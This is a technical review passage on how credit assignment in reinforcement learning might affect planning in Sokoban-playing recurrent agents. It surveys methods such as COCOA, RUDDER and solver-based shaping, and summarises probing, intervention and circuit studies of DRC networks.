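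$$\sum_t \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, r_t + \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s_t) \sum_{k\ge 1} w(s_t, a, u_{t+k})\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

The apples therefore don't contribute to the update for the key, however many points they are worth. A discount would have reduced the door reward because it comes late, while keeping most of the reward from the first apples.

The amount of noise depends on which outcome the coefficients are calculated for. An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, calculates them for reaching a later state. In Key-to-Door, a state in the apple room includes whether the agent has the key. If it does, it must have taken the key earlier, so taking the key gets a coefficient of 3 for every apple as well, and the noise returns. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified version of Hindsight Credit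 Assignment gives the same update as the basic formula that multiplies each action by its whole return.

The test environment was a corridor version of Key-to-Door with 100 steps between the key and the door. With exact coefficients, COCOA almost immediately learned to take the key, while the earlier method did barely better than the basic formula. COCOA also learned fastest when neural networks had to estimate the coefficients. As the distance increased, its performance stayed roughly level while every other method's fell. A version that identifies outcomes by the size of their reward did worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure behind the door, but a version with learned features of the rewarding object still performed well.

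These environments were small. The coefficients are harder to learn in large ones, and they depend on the policy, which changes during training. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that the main weakness of the earlier hindsight method was that its estimates lagged behind the policy. With exact hindsight probabilities, the method clearly beat standard credit assignment on all three tasks. Giving the estimator the current policy as a starting point also helped, but extra training data from a different policy sometimes made the estimates worse. An experiment that used a learned version could therefore have weaker credit assignment than intended early in training, when the policy changes quickly.

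Recent work does not offer an obvious replacement for these methods. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests which parts of the state an agent's actions control. The method counts how often each part changes after each action, and if the rates differ significantly, it credits the decisions that caused the changes. In the experiment, the agent decided whether to repair a watch and learned the financial result 50 steps later. Over 20 training runs, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach the target accuracy, while Selvakumar's implementation of RUDDER needed 3,327. In Sokoban, however, almost every move changes the agent's position, so the method would select nearly every decision for credit.

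The fastest RUDDER run in this comparison needed 1,603 episodes and the slowest needed 10,936, although the settings were the same. Agents that receive the same treatment can therefore differ greatly in how well they assign credit.

Selvakumar's second test was on a language-model agent that uses software tools. The success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but with only one training run per method, we can't tell whether the method caused the increase. Much of the other recent work Selvakumar reviews is also on language-model agents. One method estimates how much progress each step makes, and another builds a graph of the states that many attempts have passed through. Either might be adapted to Sokoban.

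### An upper bound from a solver

All the methods so far estimate credit from the agent's experience. In a small puzzle, an experimenter can instead calculate credit with a solver, a program that finds the best possible return from any position. This gives an upper bound on how strong the treatment can be.

*Potential-based shaping* is a way to pass the solver's results to the agent. The experimenter chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and changes the reward to

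$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, shaping adds each potential at one step and subtracts it at the next. If the potential is zero after the episode ends, shaping changes the discounted return from a state s only by −Φ(s). This change is the same for every action in s, so their advantages do not change. As Schulman and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the objective is the discounted return.

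Now let Φ be V*, the best possible value of each state according to the solver. In a puzzle without randomness, the shaped reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where Q* is the return from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. The best action earns zero, and every mistake immediately costs exactly as much as it reduces the best possible return. In the simplified game with four corridors, suppose the door reward comes 100 steps after the choice and γ is 0.97. The value at the start is about 0.48. Entering the right corridor earns a shaped reward of 0, and entering a blocked one earns −0.48. The penalty is small because the discount still applies, but it arrives at once and contains no noise.

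Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that learning with potential-based shaping can still be exponentially slow, because the original late reward remains in place. This objection is reasonable for rough potentials, but with exact values the potential cancels the late reward when it arrives, because V* already includes the reward at the door. The shaped rewards that follow an action then reflect only the value lost through the agent's own later mistakes. An experimenter can remove most of this effect by setting λ to 0, or all of it by using Q*(s,a) − V*(s) directly as the advantage in the policy update.

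The computing time for the calculation depends on the puzzle. An open eight-by-eight grid with four identical boxes has up to 38 million arrangements of boxes and agent, and Bush and colleagues used 900,000 levels. A six-by-six grid with two boxes has at most 21,420 arrangements, so a computer can solve it completely in a short time.

A solver also gives the agent information that better credit assignment could not. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and makes the level unsolvable, it is penalized immediately, even if it has never solved a level and so never received the reward it has lost. The treatment therefore reduces the need for exploration as well. This extra information could be the reason if planning fell, but if planning did not fall, the experimenter could at least rule out that the credit signal was still too weak.

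A more limited version avoids this problem by calculating the advantages for the agent's current policy instead of for perfect play. The experimenter restarts the game from the same state and tries each action many times. An agent that never solves a level then gets no hint that a solution exists. This requires far more simulated play, so it is practical mainly in small environments or, as a check, on a sample of states.

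### What else each treatment changes

The table compares the treatments by whether they change only the learning signal, meaning the credit that reaches each action.

| Treatment | Only the learning signal? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher λ | Yes | None, but the reach stays within the unroll and noise increases |
| Longer unroll | Only with precautions | Training of memory, number of updates, age of the data |
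| Higher discount factor | No | The objective |
| RUDDER | Nearly | What the value estimate learns; an extra network during training |
| Synthetic returns | No | The objective; a store of past states and an extra network |
| Temporal Value Transport | No | The agent's memory; what the value estimate learns |
| COCOA | Nearly | Credit for actions the agent did not take; an extra network during training |
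| Shaping with a solver | No | Information from outside the agent's experience; what the value estimate learns |

Several rows mention a side effect on the value estimate. In ordinary training, the network has to predict distant rewards, which may help build the parts of a planner. Moving rewards to earlier steps makes this prediction easier or unnecessary. Schulman and colleagues show that if the potential equals the policy's own value function, the new value is zero in every state, so there is nothing left to predict. If agents with redistributed rewards then planned less, the cause could be that they had less practice at prediction, not that direct responses had become good enough.

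The remedy is for the treatment to replace only the advantage used in the policy gradient. Both groups still train a value estimate on the original rewards, with the same loss and loss weight. COCOA and the solver provide the new advantage directly. RUDDER can provide it through a second value estimate, trained on the redistributed rewards in a separate network so that this training doesn't affect the agent's activations.

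The size of the advantages also affects exploration. IMPALA adds the policy update, the value update and a bonus for keeping the policy random. If the treatment makes advantages larger, the bonus has relatively less effect and the agent explores less. Rescaling the advantages to the same standard deviation in both groups prevents this.

With these precautions, the most useful set of treatments is probably COCOA, the solver, and 80-step returns with the memory gradient still cut at 20 steps. COCOA handles unrelated rewards best, and the solver shows what happens when credit is as good as possible. The 80-step returns stay closest to the training that produced a planning agent.

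### Checking that credit assignment improved

None of these treatments is certain to work in a new environment, so the experimenter needs a *manipulation check*, a measurement of whether credit assignment improved. A higher score is only weak evidence that it did.

One check compares the algorithm's estimated advantages with accurate reference values. In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate the reference values exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. In a larger one, repeated play approximates them well. The experimenter saves a state together with the network's memory, restarts from it with each possible action, lets the current policy finish the episode, and averages the returns. With 500 states, four actions and 200 repetitions of each action, this takes 400,000 episodes, none of which train the agent. At 100 steps each, that is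 40 million steps, about a sixth of what Bush and colleagues used for training.

The comparison should be broken down by delay. Schulman and colleagues define a response function that does this:

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The function gives how much knowing the agent's action changes the expected reward l steps later. For taking the key, it is zero throughout the apple room and positive at the door. The discounted sum of these changes over all l is the advantage. An experimenter can use the function to find decisions whose effects come late, then check whether the treatment improved the estimates for those decisions. An average over all decisions could hide a failure on the late-effect ones, because most decisions may have effects within a few steps.

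A second check measures the policy update as a whole. Meulemans and colleagues calculate the true gradient g by dynamic programming and compare it with the estimate ĝ that an algorithm produces. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2\right]}$$

The denominator includes both random noise and consistent bias. Hung and colleagues instead divide the squared length of the average estimate by its variance, which leaves out bias. An algorithm that consistently ignored the key could score well on their measure, so including bias in the denominator is better for this purpose.

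The ratio also depends on how many episodes go into each update. Suppose the true gradient has a length of 1. One method has no bias and a variance of 4, and another has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. On single episodes, their ratios are 0.25 and 1.67, so the biased method looks much better. When each update averages 16 independent episodes, the ratios become 4 and 1.98, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. The experimenter should therefore measure the ratio at the batch size used in training.

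Both groups' algorithms also need to be compared on the same episodes from the same frozen policy, as Meulemans and colleagues did. Otherwise, an agent that has already learned the task would produce different data, and the ratio would partly measure the agent's skill. The reference gradient must use the same objective, including the discount factor, for both groups. Repeating the measurement several times during training would show whether a learned method, such as RUDDER or COCOA, was slow to become accurate.

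The check may also show that the baseline had little room for improvement. The Sokoban agent solved nearly every test level, so its advantage estimates may already have been accurate for much of its training. In that case, weakening credit assignment would give a larger contrast than strengthening it. For example, setting λ to 0 limits each policy update to the next two temporal-difference errors, so all other credit has to come through the value estimate.

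## How planning was found inside Sokoban-playing agents

The baseline Sokoban agent for these treatments belongs to a family of networks that researchers have studied since 2019. They first tested the agents' behavior, then read plans from their activations, and later traced the weights that build the plans. The strength of each kind of evidence matters because an experiment on credit assignment would have to detect changes in this planning.

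### The puzzle

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The levels in these studies have an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square further if nothing is in the way. The agent cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in the mouth of a corridor can cut the agent off from everything behind it. When the grid can be any size, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

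In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agents 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step. Episodes lasted at most 120 steps. They also published the levels that the later studies used. The "unfiltered" set includes the 900,000 levels on which Bush and colleagues trained their agent and 100,000 test levels.

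To make a medium set, they trained a small agent and wiped its memory at every step. It solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this agent failed ten times in a row. An agent that has to restart its calculations at each step therefore tends to fail the medium levels, so these levels are a good place to look for benefits from longer computation.

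### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues call their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what enters its memory and what stays there. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. It updates each square from the values at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. In a DRC(3,3), the version that most of these studies examine, three such layers run three times for every move:

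1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, e<sub>t</sub>.
2. The bottom layer updates its memory from e<sub>t</sub>, its own previous output and the top layer's previous output.
3. The middle and top layers do the same, each using the new output of the layer below.
4. The network repeats the second and third stages two more times with the same weights. Each pass through the layers is a tick.
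5. A small fully connected network turns the final output into a probability for each action and a value estimate.

At tick n, layer d updates its memory c and its output h as follows:

$$c_d^{n} = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot \tanh\left(W_1 * e_t + W_2 * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_3 * h_d^{n-1} + b\right)$$

$$h_d^{n} = o \odot \tanh\left(c_d^{n}\right)$$

The gates f, i and o are grids of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the same inputs. The sign ∗ means convolution, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the agent can continue a calculation while it acts.

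Each convolution covers a three-by-three patch, so it moves information by only one square, and a route across the board takes several updates to build. A shortcut gives each layer the average and maximum of its earlier output over the whole board, which spreads coarse information faster.

The design suits Sokoban, though it contains no simulator or search procedure. The memory has the same layout as the board, and moves affect only nearby squares. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary LSTM, the agent solved 74% of the test levels instead of 99%.

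### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and instead tested for three properties that a planner should have: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time to think.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps. Networks with built-in planning structures did much worse. I2A, which runs a learned model forward, solved 84%, and ATreeC, which is shaped like a search tree, solved 57%. A large feedforward network solved 96%, but it had 53 million weights, compared with the DRC's two million. The DRC also learned faster than any of them, solving 80% of the test levels after 20 million steps, when the next best network solved 25%.

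To test generalisation further, Guez and colleagues restricted the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the smaller DRC(1,1). They also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with seven boxes, where performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

With only 1,000 training levels, the agents did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps exploration because its easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones. This could be a problem for any experiment that varies the number of layouts to separate substitution from independence, because a small set may stop the agent from finding the answers it is supposed to store.

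Another of their experiments removed the credit-assignment problem. They trained both sizes of network to copy an expert's moves, so the networks received the right answer at every step and the algorithm had no rewards to trace back. On small training sets, the two sizes made similar numbers of errors, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. If this advantage comes from planning, networks can learn to plan without weak credit assignment. But the experiment measured only how often the networks matched the expert, and the larger network may generalise better for other reasons.

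The most direct sign of planning was that agents performed better with extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of an episode while the networks kept computing. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, although they had received no new information. An ordinary LSTM did not improve with the extra steps.

These results rule out simple memorisation, but they don't show that the network represents future actions. A network might instead apply rules of thumb over several passes, such as marking squares where a box would get stuck and then marking the squares that lead to them. Such a network would also generalise well and benefit from extra ticks.

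### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent. They expected its memory to hold predictions about single squares and chose two to look for:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

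Each prediction has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the episode ended.

They then trained probes to read these answers from the activations. For each square, a layer's memory holds 32 numbers, g. For each answer k, the probe multiplies these numbers by a list of weights w<sub>k</sub> and adds the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute a route. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the raw observation of the same square. Both probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

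The table gives the F1 scores for the third layer. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The macro F1 is the average of the five scores.

| Answer | Agent approach, layer 3 | Agent approach, raw observation | Box push, layer 3 | Box push, raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
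| Up | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The agent never uses most squares again, so the raw-observation probe scores well on "never" by predicting it for almost every square. Its plain accuracy would seem good even though it correctly predicts almost none of the directions.

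A single square of raw observation is a weak comparison because it shows nothing of the surroundings. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on three-by-three patches. With the raw patch, the scores for the four directions rose to between 0.33 and 0.35 for the agent's approach and between 0.40 and 0.42 for box pushes. The probes on the third layer's activations reached 0.87 for the approach and at least 0.92 for pushes. A patch of activations still has an advantage because the convolutions have already brought in information from the rest of the board, but this only confirms that the network, not the probe, computed the predictions.

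A network can represent a route without using it to choose actions, so Bush and colleagues still needed to show that the predictions develop as a plan would and that the agent acts on them.

### How the plans form

When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, the arrows formed connected paths, many of which linked particular boxes to particular targets. The paths often contained mistakes, usually in the agent's own movements rather than in the routes for boxes. Later steps corrected almost all of these mistakes.

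Bush and colleagues followed the paths from tick to tick in handmade levels. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met. This is called *bidirectional search*, and it is efficient because each side covers only part of the distance. The network also extended several paths in the same tick, which a convolution can do because it updates the whole board at once.

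Other examples show the network revising a route. In one level, the first decoded plan takes a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to the side of the box it has to push from next, or to another box and target. Over the following ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In another level, two boxes at first have routes to the same target, although it is the only target one of them can reach. By the fifth tick, the other box has a route to a different target.

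The researchers also changed levels during an episode. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new plan in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to that route in three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. In levels without the agent on the board, the network still connected boxes to targets, though the finished plan sometimes disappeared later for reasons they could not explain.

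These examples look very much like search, but the researchers selected them, and a change from a bad route to a good one doesn't prove that the network evaluated the bad one. A more systematic test also supports the search interpretation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. In every layer, the macro F1 rose with the number of ticks, so the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour more closely although the board hadn't changed. In special levels with a corridor, the agent needed more thinking steps when the corridor was longer.

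### Sending the agent the long way

To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed the activations directly. If w<sub>k</sub> is the probe's list of weights for answer k, adding it to the memory at one square should make the network represent that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The intervention added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. It also added one direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent had entered that route or pushed the box along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers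 repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did better than one might expect on agent routes, and their results varied widely. In the third layer, the standard deviation across five sets of vectors was 38 percentage points, so some random vectors probably drove the agent off the short path quite often. The contrast in that layer is clearer for box routes.

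The interventions may work partly by making the short route look closed. Without the "never" vectors, they succeeded less often, especially for agent routes. But the researchers specified only the first square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan after four steps also follows the long route, which would be hard to explain if the vectors merely triggered single moves.

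A further experiment used another 200 levels in which the agent, without intervention, always pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor and made the level unsolvable. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed when given no thinking steps. The effect varied by layer, and in the second layer the vectors for the agent's path worked very well but those for the box did no better than random ones.

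### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy, because the correct answers depend on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve with five thinking steps but not without them.

The two measures rose together. The copies began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could read the plans well. They also became able to improve a plan during those steps early on, at about the same time as the benefit appeared. This supports the view that the extra computation improves the decoded plans.

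A correlation across training is limited evidence that the plans matter, because many abilities improve in the same period. An agent that cannot yet handle easy levels may have poor plans and also gain little from thinking, both because of that weakness. The interventions are better evidence.

Most of the planning appeared within the first fifth of training, so an experiment on credit assignment would have to start measuring early. Probe scores were somewhat higher at the end of training than after 50 million steps, so there is no sign that direct responses later replaced planning.

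However, that is only weak evidence against substitution, because the agent had little chance to store answers. The trained agent's episodes in the probe data averaged about 36 steps. At that length, 250 million steps come to about seven million episodes, or about eight for each of the 900,000 training levels. Episodes early in training were probably longer, so the actual number per level was probably lower.

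### The weights that build the plans

Probes show what a network represents but don't explain how it computes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the computation in another DRC(3,3) agent, trained for two billion steps. Its three layers have 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, hold the plan. For instance, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

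Some path channels represent roughly the next ten steps, and others represent steps ten to fifty. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

The weights between these channels build a plan in five stages:

1. The weights that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
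2. *Plan extension kernels*, which are small patches of weights between path channels, copy a high value from one square to the next. Some extend a path forward from a box and others backward from a target. Weaker kernels make the path turn, so it usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
4. The same kernels carry negative values back along the path and erase the steps that led to the obstacle. An alternative can then grow.
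5. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest path for a box wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues show the fourth stage, pruning, in a large level. A path growing backward from the target goes straight on at a junction, then turns and runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back to the junction and weakens the path there. A path in the other direction then replaces it and meets the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative value positive, the network's route went through the wall.

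They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Reversing the value's sign prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to the competition between directions, which also uses negative values in the short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues used an ablation, which removes part of a network's activity, to test whether the agent depends on the path channels. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board, which erased only what the channel had stored over time. Ablating all 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the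 researchers also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan in the path channels therefore accounts for much of the agent's success on these levels. The other channels also contribute, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of them.

A high probe score alone is not a reliable measure of how much an agent uses its plans. In a test of whether changing the activations could force a different next move, changes to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and changes along a probe's directions succeeded 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

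The competition between directions appeared very early in training. The researchers compared the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves, *self*, with the average weight to channels for other directions, *cross*:

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

The ratio is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. It rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights kept growing afterwards, so the ratio shows when the mechanism started, not when it reached full strength. Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition, so the solution is not specific to one training run.

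It is less clear whether other networks plan like this. The kernels work because the memory has the same layout as the board, so an agent without a grid-shaped memory would have to represent its routes differently. Bush and colleagues have preliminary evidence from other designs, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Pausing, and what the search is for

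The agent also seems to take extra thinking time on its own. In an earlier study, *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and a different group of co-authors found that a DRC agent often pauses for a few steps before it acts. In Taufeeque and colleagues' summary of the result, the plan changes faster during these pauses, which suggests that the agent uses them to compute. In the training environment they describe, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, ten times as much as in the work of Guez and colleagues, so a pause is worthwhile only if it leads to better moves later. In the credit-assignment experiment, an agent with a better training signal might therefore pause less because it plans less, or more because it has learned when pausing helps.

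Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that their network is the first known mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent. They have good evidence for internal search, since the network builds several routes, discards those that fail and chooses among the rest. Their evidence for the other requirement, an explicitly represented objective, is weaker. They propose that the values in the path channels act as this objective, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the route with the highest values.

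But these values do not measure how much reward a route would bring. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally picks short routes because they connect first, not because it stores a higher score for them. The circuit is compatible with describing this as a simple objective, to connect boxes to targets, or as a selection rule that worked well enough in training.

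## Measuring how much an agent plans

Calculating Δ requires a number for how much each trained agent plans. The Sokoban researchers wanted to know whether an agent plans at all, so a large gap between their results and chance was enough. But a change in credit assignment might reduce planning by only a fifth, and a measure that separates planners from non-planners could miss that reduction or change for reasons unrelated to planning.

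### Probe scores and predictable behaviour

One candidate is the probe's macro F1 minus the score of a same-sized probe that sees only the board:

$$S = F_1(\text{activations}) - F_1(\text{baseline})$$

In the third layer of the main Sokoban agent, S for the agent's own movements is about 0.62 when the probes take a single square as input and about 0.43 when they take a three-by-three patch. The agent is the same in both cases, but the larger patch helps the baseline probe more. S is therefore useful only for comparing agents measured with the same kind of probe.

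A more serious problem is that the correct answers come from the agent's own later behaviour. Suppose two agents store equally complete routes, but one steps in the planned direction on 95% of squares and the other, which acts more randomly, does so on 80%. Even a perfect reading of both plans would match the first agent's behaviour more often. Better credit assignment will probably make agents more consistent, so S could rise without any change in planning. S can also be high for an agent that follows a simple habit, such as keeping a wall on its left, if where the habit leads can be predicted from the agent's activations.

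Another standard check on probes is the *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. In a Sokoban version, the experimenter would assign each local pattern of walls and boxes an arbitrary but fixed direction, keep each direction as common as in the real data, and train the same kind of probe to predict these directions. If the probe scored well, it could learn almost any rule from the activations, so its score on the real answers would be weak evidence of a stored plan. The 160-weight probes would probably do badly on such a task, which is what the experimenter wants.

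An untrained network gives a stricter baseline than the raw board. The network has the same architecture as the agent but random weights, and a probe is trained to predict the trained agent's behaviour from the network's activations. Even random convolutions mix information from neighbouring squares, so some of what a probe finds may come from the architecture rather than training. Bush and colleagues compared their probes only with probes on the raw board, so the part of S that training produced may be smaller than 0.62.

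The experimenter also has to train new probes for every agent, because agents from different training runs can store the same information in different directions of activation space. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each saved copy of their agent, but used less data (1,000 episodes) than for the finished agent. For agents of other sizes, they used only 500 episodes. A comparison between treatments should use the same amount of data for every agent, because probes trained on less data may score lower.

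None of these controls removes the effect of predictability. A better remedy is to check the decoded plan against the rules of the game. The experimenter simulates the box routes that the probe finds and counts how many boxes would legally reach a free target. An agent that sometimes acts at random can still score well on this test because the final score doesn't depend on whether the agent carries out its plan, though the probe still learns from behaviour.

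### Choosing what to look for

A probe can find only the information it was trained to find. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer at once and had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but they only slightly outperformed their baseline. The agent stores its plan by location rather than as a timed list of actions, so a researcher who tried only these probes might have wrongly concluded that it barely plans.

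A similar problem arose in Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues first used probes to predict the agent's movements over the rest of the episode, as in Sokoban, with little success. Probes worked better when they predicted only the next 16 steps, though their scores were still fairly low. The researchers suspect the agent plans as far as its current target, such as a pill, so no fixed number of steps is quite right.

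Stronger credit assignment might change how far ahead an agent plans. If planning is probed at only one horizon, such a change could look like a change in how much the agent plans. Probing at several horizons, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, would help separate the two.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides some evidence that a poor choice of target also harms later work. The researchers gave several AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The systems had no web access and were not given the original findings, which the researchers had divided into 11 parts: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about interventions. In the researchers' own system, Station, several language-model agents choose research directions independently and read each other's papers. AI Scientist-v2 runs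 its experiments as a tree search, and in Codex Multiagent-v2 a central agent delegates work to others. The table shows the average percentage of findings each system recovered over three runs.

| System | Probing | Plan formation | Intervention | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| AI Scientist-v2 (Claude) | 52.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2 (Gemini) | 41.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
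| AI Scientist-v2 (GPT) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

Station recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average. The other systems recovered some of the probing results but none of the intervention results. After reading those systems' research records, Du and Chung concluded that the systems had chosen unsuitable probing targets early on, which limited their later analyses. This is plausible because the interventions add a vector that a probe has learned, so a probe for the wrong concept supplies the wrong vector.

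However, Du and Chung did not test this explanation by giving the other systems a better target. The systems also differed in their models and organisation. The scoring favoured the original approach because one of the 11 findings requires a probe that reads a small area of the board, and Chung also worked on the original Sokoban study. The results still give a practical reason to choose the targets on pilot agents and confirm them with interventions before training the agents for the comparison.

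### What extra thinking adds

Thinking steps provide two further measures. The first is the improvement in the decoded plan while the experimenter holds the agent still. Bush and colleagues calculated it for each saved copy of their agent as

$$G = F_1(\text{tick } 15) - F_1(\text{tick } 1)$$

The agent normally moves after three ticks, so part of this gain comes from computation it would have done anyway. Reporting the changes from tick 1 to 3 and from tick 3 to 15 separately would show how much the extra time contributes.

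The correct answers for G come from what the agent does after the pause, so if it switches between two equally good routes while it waits, the earlier plan counts as wrong. G therefore shows that the network settles on what it will do, but not whether its plan improves. Simulating the decoded routes would help here too. G is also an ambiguous measure of how much an agent plans, because an agent that finishes its plan in the first tick gains nothing from the other fourteen. If G fell under strong credit assignment, the agents might be planning less or planning faster.

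The second measure is how many more levels the agent solves with thinking steps. The count that Bush and colleagues used to follow this ability through training leaves out levels that the agent solves only without the pause. Any small disturbance to a network can turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so the net gain is safer:

$$B = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

Here n<sub>+</sub> is the number of levels the agent solves only with thinking steps, n<sub>−</sub> is the number it solves only without them, and N is the number of levels tested. Suppose that with thinking steps, an agent gains 30 levels out of 1,000 and loses 25. Counting only the gains gives 3%, but B is 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which would be no evidence that thinking helped.

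B also depends on the difficulty of the levels. An agent that already solves 95% of them can gain at most five percentage points, and an agent for which the levels are far too hard may gain nothing from any amount of extra computation. The experimenter should therefore use levels of several difficulties. When the agent has to wait for five steps, the limit on episode length should be five steps longer.

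### The corridor test

Ordinary levels differ in many ways at once, so Bush and colleagues built a set in which the main difference is how far ahead the agent has to look. Each level has a corridor with one entrance and, at its far end, a box and a target. The entrance square is also a target, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never finish the level. To finish, it has to push that box out of the way.

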